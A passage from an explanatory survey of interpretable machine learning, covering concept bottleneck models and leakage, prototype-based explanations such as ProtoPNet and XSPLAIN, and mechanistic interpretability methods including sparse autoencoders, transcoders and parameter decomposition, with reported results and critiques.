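The bottleneck cost no accuracy on the knees. On the birds it cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

To correct the model, a person replaces a predicted concept with the right value, and *f* recalculates the label. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers copied the correct values from the dataset instead of having a radiologist supply them. The benefit depended on how the model was trained. Independent models did slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but best when all ten concepts were corrected. A joint model trained with a very small *λ*, which gives little weight to concept accuracy, became slightly less accurate after correction.

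A correction shows what the model would do, which may differ from what would happen in the world. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting "swelling" can improve the model's grade, but treating the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts out of ordinary networks with linear classifiers, as TCAV does. The error was 0.68 on the knee concepts, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9% on the bird concepts, compared with 3%. A network trained only on labels may not represent a doctor's concepts in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

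### Rules written by experts

A bottleneck model learns from data how concepts determine the label, but in many fields experts can already state this as rules. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to explain an image classifier that has already been trained. In the paper's example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on those legs.

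Their method, FLUENT, works in four steps:

1. Experts supply a list of concepts and at least one rule for each class. A rule can require a concept, rule one out or allow alternatives.
2. A classifier predicts the label, and a separate detector for each concept predicts whether it is present.
3. FLUENT scores every rule by how well it fits these predictions, allowing for how common each concept is and how often each detector errs. If the detector for fuzzy hair often misses it, a reading of "not fuzzy" counts less against a rule that requires fuzz.
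4. FLUENT displays the rule with the highest score and illustrates its concepts. For a concept the rule requires, it blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time and highlights the patch whose loss lowers the detector's score most. For a concept the rule excludes, it highlights a patch in a similar photograph that does contain it.

A heatmap over the original photograph cannot highlight missing hair, so the second photograph helps a beginner understand what "no dense hair" means.

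Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with twelve pretrained networks. On photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group, it chose the expected rule between 43.8% and 98.2% of the time, depending on the network. For all twelve networks, the label implied by the chosen rule was less accurate than the classifier's own label, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. On artificial images, the rule's label was sometimes more accurate. For one weak classifier, it was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the classifier's own label.

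The bee results are hard to interpret because the researchers assumed that every photograph showed its group's typical concepts instead of checking each one. They also estimated the detectors' error rates on a set that included all the test photographs. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. It resembles the sentence the second bank gave its customer, which fitted the network's decisions but did not produce them. Mirhaji and colleagues have not yet tested whether the rules help users.

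### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues try to state what a model must satisfy for a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to understand it. Despite its name, the Standard Interpretable Model is a theory for designing and checking models. It has three premises:

1. **The model and the user agree on what each concept means.** If a change makes an apple larger in the user's judgement, it must also raise the model's score for "size". Only the direction has to match, since the numbers on a scale are arbitrary.
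2. **The output depends only on the concepts.** If turning an apple upside down changes neither its roundness nor its size, and these are the only concepts, the output must stay the same.
3. **The model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason about.** A user might accept weighted sums, for example, but nobody can follow a rule with a thousand conditions.

A plain concept bottleneck model meets the second premise by design, because the label is a function *f* of the concepts alone. It can meet the third if *f* is simple enough. Training on labelled concepts makes it more likely to meet the first but doesn't guarantee it. TCAV doesn't restrict what the network can use in its activations, so it guarantees none of the three.

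The second premise can also serve as a test. Barbiero and colleagues measured how far a model's output varies in directions that leave the concepts unchanged, on a scale where 0 means the premise holds and 1 means it fails completely. For the language model Qwen2.5, they treated the reasoning it writes alongside its answers as the concepts and found scores above 0.8. Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 human-labelled concepts built in, scored below 0.1 once they counted the 500 most active concepts. The calculation left out about 101,000 other concepts that have no human labels. Five hundred concepts are also far too many to inspect easily, and keeping only sixteen made the model's predictions worse.

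Barbiero and colleagues hold that user studies should inform the choice of premises, and that mathematics can then determine whether a model satisfies them. They argue for their three premises but do not test them on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted experiments to decide which properties of an explanation matter.

### When the vocabulary is incomplete

One objection is that a model may use something that isn't in the vocabulary. TCAV can test only the concepts that an analyst proposes, so it cannot reveal a missing one. In a bottleneck model, a missing concept lowers accuracy instead. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A plain bottleneck avoids this loss only if its concepts capture all the information the input contains about the label. Espinosa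 Zarlenga argues that this is rare in practice, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need.

A common remedy is to add a residual channel, a second path that carries information from the input to the output without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that this path might also carry information about the listed concepts. If a doctor corrected the value for "bone spur", the residual channel could still push the grade towards its old value.

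Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this. Isolation means that the residual does not affect the concept part's training, so the concept part learns to predict the label as well as it can alone and the residual learns only to correct the remaining error. Consistency means that changing a concept shifts the full model's output by as much as it shifts the concept part's output.

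They tested the idea on small language models, with between 4.2 and 9.8 million parameters, that predict the next token in simple stories. The vocabulary had 2,000 tokens, and 623 concepts were extracted automatically. The researchers compared the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
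|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Lowest | No concepts to change |
| Plain bottleneck | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Full effect, used as the standard |
| Bottleneck with unconstrained residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the plain bottleneck's |
| Bottleneck with isolated, consistent residual | Lowest of the concept models | About twice that with the unconstrained residual |
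| The same model with its residual switched off | Similar to the plain bottleneck's | Same as with the residual on |

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", but their experiment supports only part of this claim. According to the abstract, the models match ordinary ones, but according to the results section, residuals close most of the gap. With the residual on, two inputs with the same concepts can produce different outputs, so the model as a whole violates the second premise. A user can see exactly what the concepts contributed but not what the residual contributed. The experiment does show that a designer can add accuracy without compromising the part of the model that uses concepts.

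### Leakage

Even without a residual, information can get around the concepts by hiding in their scores. Suppose a joint model learns to score "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes" to a reader, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage by

*I*(*Ĉ<sub>i</sub>*; *Y*) > *I*(*C<sub>i</sub>*; *Y*)

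where *C<sub>i</sub>* is the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's representation of it, *Y* is the label, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In inter-concept leakage, the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value would.

One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than any predictor could be using only the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this extra accuracy. Leakage also explains why a correction can do harm. Setting "black wings" to exactly 1 erases the hidden difference that *f* relied on. This may have happened in the knee model with the very small *λ*.

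Such problems can occur even when concept accuracy is high. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models for the same knee and bird data. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, heatmaps showed that a predictor can be right about a concept while relying on features that aren't specific to it.

A low leakage score is not sufficient either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by several numbers, and 0.108 for one that represents it by a probability distribution. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so training does little to push extra information about the label into them.

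*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a direct remedy, rounding each concept to yes or no before *f* receives it. This would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but also real information about how clearly a concept applies. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measured the loss on the bird data by predicting the species from rounded and unrounded scores. It reports gaps of 0.58 percentage points in its by-class setting and 5.11 in its harder by-instance setting. These figures don't distinguish leaked information from legitimate information about how brown a bird is.

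Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote *The Standard Interpretable Model*, defends some leakage. When concepts are missing, bottleneck models that limit task leakage lose more accuracy than those that allow it. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict the label well even after all its concepts are corrected, and reports that the leakage then remains useful without making corrections unreliable. A reader still can't reconstruct the whole decision from the concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is true of any model with an incomplete set of concepts. That argument is weaker for a plain bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, because its concepts determine its output, although it may be less accurate.

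### The cost of labels

Someone has to label the concepts, and describing 11,788 birds by 112 attributes requires about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. The answers were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its members the same attributes. They point out that labels can also save effort. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary model trained on all of it. This can save effort because a doctor who is already looking at an x-ray can note a bone spur with little extra work, while another x-ray requires another patient.

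Automatic labelling is cheaper than labelling by hand. Nguyen and colleagues describe label-free bottleneck models, for which the user only needs to list the concepts. A model trained on images and text, such as CLIP, then scores how well each concept fits each picture. Post-hoc bottleneck models add concepts to a network that is already trained, which preserves more of its accuracy. However, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, even in tests by the label-free models' own developers. Label-free models also require concepts that someone can put into words and a labelling model that covers the field.

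Automatic labels can undermine the shared meaning that concepts were chosen for. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red and checked whether three vision-language models could rank them by redness. CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 disagreed with one another in most cases and often with the correct order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also change their answers when the same two pictures swapped places. The researchers then gave Moondream2's image encoder a set of reference pictures sorted by redness, matched each test picture to the nearest one, and recovered the correct order without retraining. This shows that the encoder represented differences in redness even though the model's answers about "red" were unreliable.

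## The view that explanations should use examples and prototypes

Concept-based explanations require someone to name the concepts and label data with them. An explanation can instead show a similar case, which doesn't require named concepts.

Supporters of this approach argue that people already make difficult decisions by comparing new cases with known ones. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cite research on the fire service, where skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical one in which certain actions usually work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, give the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours.

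An example also includes detail that a short list of features leaves out. A list can mention a cardinal's crest, but a photograph shows how tall the crest is and how the red meets the black around the bill. A real example also shows which properties occur together. Chilli powder and vanilla might both be common in a group of recipes even though no recipe uses both, and a list of common ingredients would not show this.

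### Choosing prototypes from data

The Bayesian Case Model sorts cases into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is one real case, and a short list of the features that matter for it. In a collection of recipes, it found a chilli cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose listed features were beer, chili powder and tomato. The list is useful because a case need not resemble its prototype in every way. As Kim, Rudin and Shah point out, someone who shares our taste in horror films can help us choose one, even if their taste in cartoons differs from ours.

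The model assumes that cases copy their prototype on the listed features and vary freely on the rest. It gives each possible value *v* of a feature a weight:

*g*(*v*) = *λ*(1 + *c*) if the feature is on the list and *v* is the prototype's value, and *λ* otherwise

Suppose *λ* = 1, *c* = 50, the feature is colour with the options red, green and blue, and the prototype is green. If colour is on the list, green has a weight of 51 and the others have 1 each, so about 96% of the cluster should be green. Otherwise, each option should appear about a third of the time. An algorithm infers probable clusters, prototypes and lists from the data. For handwritten digits, the lists included blank areas. A blank area on the left can distinguish a 7 from a 9, which has its loop there.

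Prototypes alone can give a false impression of uniformity. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, therefore add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It measures the gap by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = *A* − 2*B* + *C*

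Here *A* is the average similarity between pairs of cases in the dataset, *B* is the average similarity between cases and prototypes, and *C* is the average similarity between pairs of prototypes. All three averages include pairs of a case with itself. *B* rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and *C* penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of dogs: four indoors, four on grass and two in costumes. Similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, so *A* is 0.36. A single indoor prototype gives a discrepancy of 0.36 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.56, while a single costume prototype gives 0.96. Adding a grass prototype to the indoor one reduces the discrepancy to 0.06, but adding a costume prototype instead reduces it only to 0.26. With a limit of two prototypes, MMD-critic would choose one indoors and one on grass.

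It then selects the cases whose average similarity to the dataset differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. A dog in costume has an average similarity of 0.2 to the dataset and 0 to the prototypes, a difference of 0.2. For the other dogs the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of 0.1, so a dog in costume becomes the criticism. When there are several criticisms, an extra term favours variety among them.

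MMD-critic adds one case at a time because there are too many combinations to try. A thousand photographs contain about 10<sup>23</sup> possible sets of ten. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that this stepwise search comes with a guarantee on how close the result is to the best possible set.

There is little evidence that criticisms help people. In a pilot study, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo asked three people 21 questions each. For each question, participants assigned a new image to one of two groups after seeing all the images, prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, or a random selection. They did best with prototypes and criticisms, although they took longer. A NIPS reviewer noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well.

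Both methods summarise a dataset, but they do not show that a neural network trained on the same data compares new cases with the chosen examples. An explanation can show this only if the comparison is part of the network.

### ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues built such a network, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet. Its prototypes are parts of images, such as a head or a wing, so different parts of a bird can match different training photographs. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

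1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
2. ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance *d*² between each patch's list and each prototype's list, then converts it into a similarity:

 *s* = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)]

3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

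The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. With *ε* = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4, and an exact match gives about 9.2.

Suppose the class "northern cardinal" has three prototypes. The similarities and weights below are invented.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
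| Bill | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Tail | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Class score | | | 9.7 |

If "summer tanager" scores 7.2 and every other class scores lower, the network answers "summer tanager". The explanation shows each prototype beside the patch that matched it, with the similarity and the weight. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392.

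Training has three stages. The first adjusts the prototypes and the network's description of patches together. A clustering term draws some patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right class, and a separation term pushes patches away from prototypes of other classes. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class, so a person can look at the image the prototype came from. The third adjusts the weights, driving those between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it does not look like a tanager".

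ProtoPNet trains on photographs labeled only by species, without labels for the bird's parts. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, with six image networks as its base. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the same network without prototypes in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

### Comparing numbers of prototypes and features

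Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether people can handle as many prototypes as features. In an earlier, related experiment, Kim, Rudin and Shah gave 24 people recipes described only by their ingredients and asked which of four to six clusters each recipe belonged to. Half the questions represented each cluster with a prototype recipe from the Bayesian Case Model, and the other half used a list of the cluster's top ingredients from a standard statistical model. The researchers made each list as long as the corresponding prototype and hid the recipes' names and the lists of important features.

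The participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with lists, and took about 32 seconds per question with either. People can therefore use at least four to six prototypes at once when each is a short list of familiar things. A patient's record with two hundred entries would be much harder to use. The experiment varied the model as well as the kind of explanation, so better clusters may account for part of the difference.

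The number of prototypes a reader has to examine also depends on what the explanation covers. Chen and colleagues gave ProtoPNet ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. A reader has to compare about twenty to see why the model chose "northern cardinal" over "summer tanager", and look at all 2,000 to understand the whole model. More prototypes can also improve accuracy. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, from at most 80.2% for a single network, but tripled the number of prototypes per species to as many as thirty.

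The number of prototypes in an explanation does not measure the mental effort of comparing them. Kim, Rudin and Shah note that this effort grows with the complexity of the similarity measure. A reader can count the ingredients two recipes share, but cannot check the distance between two lists of several hundred numbers that a network calculated.

### Similarity to the network and similarity to the eye

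ProtoPNet is trained to separate species, and nothing in that training requires patches the network represents as similar to look alike to a person. Chen and colleagues found that they usually did. For example, the patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose closest patches came from several species usually showed background, and the researchers could remove them automatically.

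In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image patches ProtoPNet treats as similar may not look similar to a person. When they made barely noticeable changes to photographs, the network could produce matches that made no sense to a viewer. Both noise designed for the purpose and the traces left by JPEG compression had this effect. Projection doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that a prototype comes from a real photograph, not that the patches the network places near it will look similar.

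The explanation is still faithful in one respect, because the network uses the similarity score in its calculation. But the caption "this looks like that" can lead viewers to assume that the network responds to the resemblance they see. The picture of the prototype is an estimate. ProtoPNet stretches a 7 by 7 map of matching scores to the size of the photograph, then displays the smallest rectangle around the pixels with the highest 5% of scores.

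The HIVE study (2022) tested whether such explanations help people judge predictions. It compared four methods, including ProtoPNet, in experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led participants to trust even wrong predictions and did not let them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking participants to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely. It also criticises HIVE for sorting prototypes by class and hiding the similarity scores. A viewer who sees that the head scored 6.5 and the wing 0.7 can give the head more weight, as the model does. The 2023 paper proposes a more direct test, in which people see ten prototypes and guess which class the model chose. Numbers replace the class names, so that knowing about birds is less of an advantage.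 The criticism weakens HIVE as a test of ProtoPNet's full explanation, but not as evidence that convincing pictures can create misplaced trust. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* used a version of the game "Guess who?" and a user study, and also concluded that prototypes are far from definite explanations.

### Which property of the prototype matters

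A prototype, like a heatmap, does not show which property matters, but two pictures narrow the choice because the relevant property should be present in both.

The Bayesian Case Model avoids the problem by listing the important features alongside each prototype. This is easy for recipes, whose features already have names. For photographs, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much a prototype's matches depend on hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation. A viewer might then learn that the crest matched mainly because of its colour. Naming features again requires a vocabulary that somebody chose in advance, so the explanation no longer consists only of examples.

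### Prototypes that illustrate a trained network

Some newer methods use prototypes to illustrate what a network has already learned, instead of making it classify inputs by comparing them with prototypes. *TraNCE* (2025), for example, extracts concepts from an image network and uses MMD-critic to choose training images that illustrate them.

Galus, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *XSPLAIN*, apply the idea to three-dimensional objects. Their data comes from Gaussian splatting, which represents an object by many small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. XSPLAIN works as follows:

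1. It divides the space around the object into a grid of 7 by 7 by 7 cells. A network describes each cell by 256 numbers, called channels, and classifies the object from their averages.
2. Once the network is trained, XSPLAIN freezes it and learns a matrix *U* that rotates the channels. The rotation aims to make each channel stand out from the others in the cell where it is most active.
3. For each rotated channel, it finds the training objects that activate the channel most. These are the prototypes.
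4. To explain a prediction, it picks the channels that contributed most, highlights the cell where each is most active, and shows the matching prototypes.

The rotation does not change any prediction. If *W* is the classifier's weights and *z* its averaged channels, XSPLAIN replaces *z* with *Uz* and *W* with *WU*<sup>T</sup>. Because *U* is a rotation, *U*<sup>T</sup>*U* cancels out, and the scores are the same as before:

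(*WU*<sup>T</sup>)(*Uz*) = *Wz*

This avoids the loss of accuracy that prototypes can cause. On one dataset, XSPLAIN kept the original network's accuracy of 88.0%, while training for classification and interpretability together gave between 62.5% and 72.6%. However, the prototypes no longer take part in the decision. Deleting them all would not change any prediction, although Galus and colleagues describe XSPLAIN as interpretable by design. The quality of the explanation depends on how well the objects chosen to illustrate a channel match it.

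That match may be loose. Galus and colleagues measure a channel's purity by taking the cell where the channel is most active and dividing its activation by the overall size of the activations there. A purity of 100% means that no other channel is active in that cell. In a test on ordinary point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface, the rotation raised average purity from 13.0% to 22.5%. The other channels together were still much stronger, so the prototypes might resemble the object because of them. In a separate test on toys, erasing the five most active cells lowered accuracy by 6.82%, so the highlighted regions do affect predictions.

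Galus and colleagues also asked 51 people to choose the best explanation for each of three predictions. The explanations came from XSPLAIN, LIME and a version of Shapley values for three-dimensional data. Of the 153 choices, 74 went to XSPLAIN, 51 to the Shapley method and 28 to LIME. The preference was not statistically significant for the third prediction alone. Participants' average confidence that the model was right did not differ significantly between the methods. XSPLAIN always appeared last and was the only method that showed other objects for comparison, either of which may have influenced the choices.

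Participants did not have to predict what the model would do with a new object. In the recipe experiment, people did much better with prototypes than with lists but reported no significant preference between them, so asking people which they prefer is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

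## The view that units should be found inside the network

XSPLAIN uses prototypes to illustrate features inside a network. Many researchers now study such features directly and treat them as the units of explanation, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

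The strongest argument for this view is that if the aim is to learn what a model computes, the units have to be the ones the model uses, and people may not have names for them. TCAV, for example, can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to test for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a network may contain structure people have no words for, so researchers may need to invent some. They cite evidence that grandmasters can improve their play by learning concepts extracted from a chess program.

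### Why single neurons are poor units

The neuron is the obvious first candidate for a unit, because it is already part of the network and an analyst can simply record its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies from around 2015 in which researchers inspected neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

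Most neurons are harder to describe. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a high activation doesn't show which of them is present. According to *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), only a small fraction of neurons respond to a single concept.

The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

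*v*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *v*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *v*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. This gives 1 for the first feature. The other two come to −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct even though the first neuron contributes to every feature. If the first two features are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and each reads 0. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time. Language plausibly meets this condition, since a sentence about watermelons rarely involves tax law or chess.

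In this example the units are directions, and looking at either neuron alone would not reveal them. In a real network, the analyst doesn't know the directions and needs a method for finding them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations. The idea comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. An analyst runs the network on a large collection of text, records the list of activations *x* at one layer for every token, and trains a small second network with two parts:

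Encoder: *a* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

Decoder: *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry *a<sub>i</sub>* says how active latent *i* is, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds them up, along with a constant *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Training minimises

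‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using latents. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The penalty matters because different latent activations can reconstruct the same input. With the three directions above, the activations (2, 0, 0) reconstruct *x* = (2, 0) exactly, and so do (3, 1, 1), because the directions sum to zero. The penalty is 2*λ* for the first solution and 5*λ* for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single latent. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. With *λ* = 0.2, the loss is smallest when the active latent is 1.9 instead of 2. Some newer autoencoders avoid this by keeping only the *k* largest activations and setting the rest to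 zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

These dictionaries can be very large. One autoencoder for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has about a million latents. Roughly 107 of them are active for a given token, so a complete account of one token at one layer would include about that many units.

Reconstruction errors make a model perform worse. Researchers measure how much worse by replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction and running the rest of the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a test on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents. Replacing one layer's activations reduced GPT-4's performance to the level it had reached after 10% of its training computation.

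The autoencoder itself also takes a lot of compute. LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. An autoencoder with a million latents for just one of its 32 layers would have about 8.2 billion parameters, slightly more than the model itself.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A latent comes with a number instead of a name, and nobody can inspect a million of them by hand. Researchers therefore let language models write the descriptions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, outline the standard procedure:

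1. The researchers collect passages in which the latent is active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "mentions of watermelon".
3. A language model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the latent's real activations and give the description a score.

Testing the description on new passages prevents it from scoring well merely by fitting the examples it came from. But a good score shows only that the description predicts when the latent is active. Joshi and colleagues stress that this correlation doesn't establish that the network uses the latent, and that descriptions can score well even on random structure. To find out whether a latent affects the output, a researcher has to change the latent and observe the output.

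A description can also suggest that a latent covers more cases than it does. If every passage that activates a latent is a harmful request, "harmful requests" is a reasonable description, but the latent may be inactive for many other harmful requests. Someone using the latent to detect harmful requests would miss those. Tian and colleagues call the share of relevant cases that activate a latent its sensitivity.

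The test of a latent's sensitivity starts with fifteen short snippets that activated it. GPT-4.1-mini is asked for ten similar ones, and the sensitivity is the share of these new snippets that also activate the latent. The prompt doesn't include a description of the latent, so a badly worded description can't distort the result.

Unsuitable snippets might have caused some of the failures, so human judges compared new snippets with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Unsuitable snippets therefore don't seem to explain most of the failures, although the test included only 62 failed snippets and one author helped with the ratings.

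Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents in the Gemma autoencoder with description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new snippets, and 23 to at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

One known cause is absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both "maths" and "algebra", activating only "algebra" on an algebra problem incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both. The "maths" latent then stays inactive on algebra problems, an exception that its description doesn't mention. The measured averages may also be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders.

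### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder describes a step of the computation. It usually imitates a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. The encoder reads the MLP's input *x*, and the decoder has to produce the MLP's output:

‖MLP(*x*) − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*

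Each latent adds one direction to the output when the input contains another direction strongly enough. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single latent can add to the output of several layers. Researchers link these latents into circuits to trace how a model reaches an answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder replaces the MLP with a function of a different form. The transcoder may produce similar outputs on its training text but compute them differently, so researchers can't be sure it will match the model on other kinds of text. It also doesn't show which of the model's own parameters to edit to change the model's behaviour.

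### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the imitation and divides up the network's own weights. A weight matrix *W* turns a list of activations *x* into a new list *Wx*. The method writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *u<sub>c</sub>* *v<sub>c</sub>*<sup>T</sup>

Each piece measures how much of the direction *v<sub>c</sub>* the activations *x* contain and adds that amount of the direction *u<sub>c</sub>* to the output. For example, if *v<sub>c</sub>* is (1, 0), *u<sub>c</sub>* is (0, 3) and *x* is (2, 5), the piece reads 2 and writes (0, 6). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by its read direction, its write direction and a function that indicates when the piece matters. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

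An earlier version needed as much memory for each component as for the entire model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method cheaper by splitting each matrix separately into the simple pieces above. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this version to a complete, though small, language model. They trained a second network to estimate the importance of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.3 means that scaling the piece by any factor between 0.3 and 1 should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The training loss has five terms:

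- the change in the output when the pieces are scaled down by random permitted amounts;
- the change in the output when a search picks the permitted amounts that do the most damage;
- a penalty on total importance, so that each token needs few pieces;
- a penalty on pieces that matter for many tokens, which discourages a piece from doing several jobs;
- a penalty on the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces.

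The search for damaging amounts prevents pieces from being judged unimportant just because their effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would miss their importance. The search can find that removing just one changes the score.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up with noticeable importance. On average, 205 pieces had some importance for a given token. The table shows the model's loss in predicting text when it ran on the pieces (lower is better). The last column gives the share of the original model's training computation needed to reach the same loss.

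| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces scaled down by random permitted amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model well, but the roughly 205 that supposedly matter for a token reproduce it less closely. A longer search for damaging amounts also broke the decomposition. The KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs differ from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable.

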